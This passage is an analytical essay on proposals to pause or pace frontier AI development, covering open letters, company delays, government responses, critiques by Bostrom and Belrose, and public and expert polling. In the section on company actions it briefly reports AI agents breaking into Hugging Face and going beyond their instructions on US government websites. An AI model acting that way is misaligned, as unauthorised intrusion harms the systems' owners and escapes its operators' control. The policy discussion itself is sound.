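Campaigns to slow the AI industry offer more direct evidence than these older cases. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter. Its signers asked every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

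No pause followed. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and in July Musk introduced his own AI company, xAI. Nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 in the next six months anyway, because OpenAI's rivals needed longer to catch up. A six-month pause would probably have changed little that the public could see in 2023, though it might have delayed the models of 2024.

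### Calls from inside the industry

In 2026, AI developers began to call for a slowdown themselves. Early that summer, Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

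In July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. More than 1,300 of them signed it. Unlike the signers of 2023, they named no date or length of time. IFP notes that they also gave no specific evidence for their main claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this is dangerous, and that an option to slow down would help. IFP finds good support only for rapid progress towards automation. A simple forecast by METR, for example, has AI doing more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The letter's vagueness probably made it easier to sign, but it also makes the signatures weak evidence of support for any particular policy.

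On 12 September Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much as some banks have government supervisors among their staff. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, partly because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law.
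- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the proposal within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it. This was a marked change from 2023, when no head of a leading laboratory stopped training. But, like Hassabis's and Amodei's remarks in January, this support required no sacrifice until somebody organised a joint slowdown. IFP describes Hassabis as the former chief executive of Google DeepMind, so his support may not have committed Google to anything.

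### Three designs for going slower

A week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project published its four options for American regulation. It would start with a temporary pause, because that is the easiest to impose. It would then either require minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research or allow only older models to help with AI research. Finally, it would set a ceiling on risk.

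A company could get around the minimum share of compute for safety research by calling almost any experiment safety research. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results of everything they ran on that compute. A company that used the compute to make its models stronger would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might then keep their best methods out of their safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The project suggests starting with about 5% of compute and raising the share to 25% if the scheme works.

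People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development should find the rule about older models fairly easy to accept, because if they are right, the rule would hardly slow anyone down.

A risk ceiling comes closest to the project's goal, but it depends on the judgment of outside assessors. Companies would pressure these assessors, and a government could use them against a company it disliked. The suggested limit of about 1% per company per month would also allow a large total risk. Three companies at that limit would create a 40% chance of catastrophe in 17 months and a 60% chance in 30 months. A longer slowdown would therefore need a lower ceiling.

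The project's members agree that aggressive pacing should begin by the time companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median estimates of when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin it now, but all support a moderate trial.

IFP's "if-then" version would not slow anything down until automated research crossed a set threshold of danger. Companies would then move staff and compute out of the riskiest research and into either spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. Its appeal is that optimists and pessimists could agree on the threshold, because optimists expect never to reach it. IFP also wants any early measures to be worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small, and to avoid putting careful companies at a disadvantage.

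But IFP has not yet proposed a threshold, and a government might take too long to agree that companies had crossed one. The AI Futures Project also warns that by the time everyone accepts that AI has fully automated coding, companies may already have built something more dangerous.

Amodei outlined a law for the leading companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. According to Parekh, the law would require a risk assessment whenever a company began training a frontier model or using it internally. Outside testers could block training as well as release, and evaluators would work inside every company. Companies couldn't train or deploy models above set capability levels unless their safety and security had kept up.

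The most original part would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. To see what this could achieve, suppose that the first of five new generations of models takes six months to develop, each later generation takes half as long as the one before, and all development stops during each wait.

| Wait before a new model may help build the next | Time to develop five generations |
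|---|---|
| None | 11.6 months |
| 14 days | 13.5 months |
| 60 days | 19.5 months |
| 90 days | 23.5 months |

These numbers are invented, and the real delays would be shorter because people and older models would keep working during the wait. The table still shows why a fixed wait matters more as AI research speeds up. Waiting 90 days makes a six-month generation take 50% longer and an 11-day generation take about nine times as long.

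In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay published the same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. This would limit how far AI advances as well as how fast. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that they want the limits to change over time and companies to share safety standards.

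### What the companies did

OpenAI was the first to slow down, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI also began to monitor its models much more closely, and estimated that this would take about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

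In late September OpenAI again stopped training its latest models, just after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. Days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the public waited only a month or two longer for a model of this kind.

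When Amodei published his essay in November, Anthropic postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from that month until at least January. It also promised not to use any new frontier model to improve its successors for 14 days. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees into safety and security, on top of dozens it had already moved.

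These delays lasted weeks, and most of them stopped only one part of the work, though OpenAI acknowledged that its own were costly. Lifland estimates that postponing a large training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which suggests that Anthropic's postponement achieved very little by itself. Moving a hundred skilled people from capabilities work to safety work may matter more and could last longer.

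Google did not visibly slow down. The testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in November that Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks. This shows that two of the three leading American companies could slow some of their work without the third following. It doesn't prove that Google took advantage of its rivals' restraint, because a company's releases don't indicate how fast it is training its next models.

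Giansiracusa's doubts about Anthropic now look partly justified. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But Giansiracusa was wrong if he meant that Anthropic would not slow down at all.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after its announcement. This suggests that investors may not punish every delay, but the evidence is weak because the company had only just gone public and rumours were circulating about a breakthrough in its research.

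### What governments did

The day after Amodei's September essay appeared, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium in two television interviews and said that companies were responsible for making AI safe. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, also reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told the laboratories to go ahead and to stop pretending they needed permission. That is a fair reply to a company that could slow down alone, but a poor one to Amodei's second step, since competitors may need permission to slow down together. Saunders notes that Congress already had a draft antitrust bill of the kind the laboratories wanted, but that House leaders had scheduled a vote on data centres' electricity costs instead.

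Trump said in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China. That same week, however, he and President Xi agreed to share information about AI dangers, and the two governments arranged a hotline for reporting incidents. The White House also published an Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Amodei, it supported steps in the accord similar to having outside evaluators inside companies.

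Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese government said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Voice of America reported that the American treasury secretary described an agreement to keep people involved in military decisions, but neither government put it in a written statement. The talks make later cooperation somewhat easier to imagine, but neither government has agreed to any delay.

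### Who should set the pace

Sacks's main charge is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Axios reported in December that he used the term for Amodei's November plan. In October he had complained more specifically about a bill he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) explains that the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model.

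Sacks has a point about that number. H100 chips running at half their top speed would need about 2.8 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost less than $6 million, which many start-ups can afford. But Congress could choose a higher number, and Amodei's November outline covers only companies at or near the frontier. The waiting period in particular would slow Anthropic and leave a small competitor free to catch up, so it seems poorly suited to protecting an established company.

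Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and that it was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. A leading company gains from a slowdown that preserves its lead, even if its chief executive is sincere.

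The best evidence for Karpf's view is that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic will voluntarily wait only 14. A company that waited three months while its rivals didn't could lose its lead, so this difference isn't necessarily hypocrisy. It does show that even a worried company can be expected to show little restraint without a common rule. Karpf and Amodei both see a need for public regulation, whereas Johnson and Sacks would leave the decision to the companies.

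Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. Congress may become more willing to regulate AI after Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Trump could still veto a bill.

### Predictions about calls for a pause

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or the push for one, could do harm. Nine require an actual pause or an agreement to pause. The record since 2023 can test only the other five, which concern the effects of calling for a pause.

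One concern is that people who warn of danger lose credibility if everyone ignores them and no catastrophe follows. For a while this seemed to be happening. In February 2025, US Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". But a year and a half later, the heads of several leading companies were calling for a slowdown. The loss of credibility didn't last, at least within the industry, probably because AI had become much more capable and had started to cause incidents.

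Bostrom also feared that leading companies would unite against criticism, play down the risks and sideline safety researchers. In public, the largest companies have mostly done the opposite. The backlash came instead from the White House, House leaders and the main supplier of chips. Some safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, but according to Nolan this was because they thought it was speeding up the automation of AI research. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading.

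His prediction of extremism has come true on a small scale. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay indoors after a reported threat from someone once involved with Stop AI, a protest group. The campaign as a whole has remained peaceful. Opinion is less polarised than he feared, since candidates of both parties campaigned on the harms of AI in 2026.

It is harder to judge whether calls for a pause have intensified competition with China. Trump cites that competition as a reason not to slow down, but American leaders were already saying this before 2023. Worry about AI has also given the two governments a subject to discuss, so the calls could have either intensified or eased the competition.

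The last of the five is badly designed regulation that adds paperwork without making anyone safer. Congress has passed no law to pace AI, so this hasn't happened at the federal level. IFP considers such regulation a serious danger and cites a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example of what frightened politicians might do. Such a ban would slow AI research but also remove computing power that people could use to solve other problems.

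### Predictions about a pause itself

A few months after the first letter, Belrose made a similar list in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She expected that a realistic pause would cover only some Western countries. Companies would then exploit loopholes, the least careful researchers would move abroad or work in secret, and other governments would try to get ahead. Hostility between countries that paused and countries that didn't could lead to war.

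Company delays are a poor substitute for a government pause, but they offer a little evidence about her predictions. Google's releases fit her expectation that progress would continue wherever a pause didn't apply. Anthropic postponed one stage of training but continued other research, which is similar to the loopholes she described. There is no sign that researchers left either company for a less careful country, though a pause of a few weeks would give them little reason to.

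Belrose also thought that a pause would damage safety research by leaving researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4 to study. She argued that before 2020, when they had no general-purpose models, their theories achieved little. Amodei's case for studying present models makes this objection weaker than it was in 2023, but OpenAI's experience partly supports her. When OpenAI shut down risky workloads in July, it probably had to stop some safety research too, and it later gave that research priority when moving to more secure systems. A badly designed pause could easily obstruct the safety research that is meant to justify it.

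Her confidence in alignment has held up less well. She found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned, and she thought training would almost surely make secret hostile plans less likely. The incidents of 2026 show that stronger systems can behave in ways their developers neither intended nor noticed in time, though they don't show that models have such plans.

Nobody can yet judge the claim about overhang that Belrose and Bostrom both make. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every two and a half years, which would make it 16 times as great after a ten-year pause. If it instead grew 1.5 times a year, as Genewein and colleagues report, it would be 58 times as great. At that rate, it grows by about 5% during a delay as long as Anthropic's six-week postponement, so the delays so far provide almost no evidence about the jump that might follow a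 long one.

Bostrom warns that if a pause exempted national security, research could move from companies into secret military projects with less outside scrutiny and perhaps worse alignment work. This warning is also untested, since none of the American proposals has got far enough for Congress to decide on such an exemption. Attempts so far also haven't tested his fears that enforcing a pause would require a powerful control apparatus, that a pause would cause a recession, or that one side would cheat on an international agreement.

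He also warns that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban. The companies' delays have carried little risk of that, because each company can end its own delay at any time and has strong commercial reasons to do so. A government pause could last much longer, because officials would have to agree to end it.

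## What researchers, forecasters and the public judge

People mostly sign letters about AI because they agree with them, while surveys also reach people who disagree or have hardly thought about the matter. Surveys show what people want and how widely informed opinion varies, but not whether a delay would do any good.

### Researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. One question was what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would be best for humanity's future. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 4.8% wanted much slower progress, 29.9% somewhat slower, 22.8% somewhat faster and 15.6% much faster. Another 27% preferred the current speed, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*. Slightly more researchers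 wanted faster progress (38.4%) than slower progress (34.7%).

The "current speed" in the survey was the speed in 2023, and someone content with it then might want to slow down now. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated this survey as the most recent large one, so there is no good measure of researchers' views since then.

AI Impacts also asked 1,321 of the researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. A separate group estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. This small change in wording doubled the median, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome and so can't be more likely than all the ways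 together. Sarma and colleagues found that wording can also shift researchers' estimated arrival dates for general AI by 10 to 15 years.

Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited took part in its survey. Without assumptions about the rest, the share of all invited researchers who wanted slower progress could be anywhere from 5% to 90%. That share is probably much closer to the survey's 35% than to either extreme, but the narrow lead of respondents who wanted faster progress is very weak evidence about the whole group.

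Surveys of people who chose to attend an event are even less representative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a similar extinction question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean in 2023.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those who knew least about safety research were the least worried. Learning about the dangers may make experts worry, but experts who already worry may equally be the ones who read about them.

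### Slow down or stop

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The view that it was too fast was more common among Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%). Public concern predates that month's warnings from AI companies. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports a figure of 71% from another poll in May, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that about 60% supported the proposed six-month pause in 2023.

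Americans' support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the alternatives pollsters offer. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules. More than two-thirds agreed with it, the progressive news site Common Dreams reported. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options that same month, and 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

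The samples and questions differed in other ways, but the most likely explanation is that many people who accept a pause when it is the only option they are asked about would prefer something milder. Politicians who claim that two-thirds of the public supports a pause are probably overstating that support. The evidence that a majority wants slower development seems much stronger.

### What changes the answer

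Some pollsters mention a benefit of speed in their questions or make safety a condition. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that mentioned China, and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a poll that mentioned innovation. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters on whether they agreed with several safety requirements.

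| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation? | 59% strict, 25% minimal |
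| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Require independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Should companies wait to build smarter-than-human AI until they can show it can be controlled? | 82% agree |

Mentioning China does little to reduce support for caution. The AP-NORC poll is consistent with this. About 80% of adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while fewer than half thought the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

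Support for restraint rises to more than 80% when the question includes a safety condition, but that question is easy to answer, because few people would say that companies should build something they can't control. The AI Policy Institute's format probably raised the figure further, because some people agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out.

None of these questions mentions what people would lose through delay. Someone who favours careful development might not accept a ten-year wait for a cancer cure in exchange for, say, a two-percentage-point reduction in the risk of extinction. Bostrom's calculations depend on that kind of trade-off, so these polls can't show whether the public would accept his dates.

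### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably and strong public support for building it. The prohibition would not cover weaker AI.

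The signers were far more varied than those of most AI letters. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Fortune (2025) counted more than 1,000 signers at launch, and tens of thousands signed later.

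The signatories didn't all want the same thing. Stuart Russell said the statement was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry said there was no need for superintelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the institute deliberately left the terms loose because lawyers could settle the details once enough people wanted a ban. That is sensible for a petition, but it postpones the hardest question, which is who would decide that scientists agreed. Researchers were so divided in 2023 that a broad consensus could take decades.

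The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. This includes 30% who said "never", according to the pollster's full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible.

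Tegmark concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This is an overstatement, because the 95% includes people who were unsure and people who were happy for companies to develop superintelligence in the normal commercial way.

The detailed results also suggest that many respondents had no settled opinion. They rated each policy separately, and 64% supported an immediate pause. At least as many supported regulating AI like software, which companies can normally sell without official approval, so at least 28% must have supported both. Almost a quarter said that the possible extinction of humanity was a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI, which seems more likely to reflect confusion about the question than a considered view.

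Most people (58%) also thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. People who knew more about what AI can already do were more worried about extinction, which 79% of them considered a good reason not to develop it, compared with 48% of those who knew least. Working in the AI industry seems to have a different effect, since 52% of people who did so supported unrestricted development, although heavy regulation was still their most popular choice. This group was small, but the result is a reminder that experts often have a stake in the answer.

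### Other countries

People in Britain seem to hold similar views to Americans. In a January 2025 YouGov poll commissioned by the campaign group ControlAI, 60% supported outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. Attitudes differ much more elsewhere. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea.

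China appears to be among the countries most enthusiastic about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% of Americans. The survey was conducted online, and its Chinese respondents were wealthier, better educated and more urban than the general population. Some may also have hesitated to criticise a technology their government promotes. People can like AI products and still want superintelligence to come later, so the survey is weak evidence of what Chinese people think about delay. It does suggest that the Chinese government would face less public pressure to slow down than the American government.

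### Forecasts of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the May and June 2026 survey, which asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers for two speeds of progress.

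| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is still only a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These forecasts come closest to estimating what delay would achieve. If slowing AI down reduced the risk of catastrophe by eight percentage points, and every such catastrophe killed everyone, that reduction would justify a delay of about ten years even on Bostrom's simplest person-affecting calculation, in which 0.8% of the population dies during each year of waiting.

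But the experts were comparing two possible worlds, not forecasting the effect of a pause. Progress might be slow because general AI is very hard to build, and it might then not arrive this century. If general AI were easy to build, a government that imposed a delay would still have to deal with foreign rivals, hidden chips and an overhang. The effect of a deliberate delay could therefore be much smaller than eight points, though an agreement that used the extra time for safety research might do better than slow progress alone.

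Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether this would end in catastrophe, since some expected smaller disasters to bring protective laws first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Members of the public gave only 35%, although 73% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

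### How far experts and superforecasters differ

Experts and superforecasters used to be much further apart on the largest dangers. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster at about 2%. The institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Weeks of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

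Different expectations about the speed of AI progress no longer seem to explain the disagreement about extinction risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. The sceptics were probably sceptical mainly because they thought extinction would be hard to bring about, however capable AI became.

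Past accuracy doesn't show whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 forecasts from the 2022 tournament that had come due by mid-2025, and found that the two groups had done equally well overall. Both badly underestimated some advances in AI. On average, experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 2%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

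Short-term questions are also a poor test of forecasts about unprecedented events. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, another puts it at 0.08%, and both seem equally credible. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, the odds in favour of the more optimistic forecaster rise only from 1 to about 1.01. Even decades without a catastrophe would barely distinguish them, and knowing who forecast better would be of little use after one happened.

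Sarma and colleagues also point out that a government that knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend asking forecasters what would happen under different policies. For delay, the institute could ask for the risk of catastrophe with and without a verified two-year pause by the United States and China. The answers would be more useful than another estimate of the overall danger, but nobody could check both forecasts, because the two countries will either pause or not.
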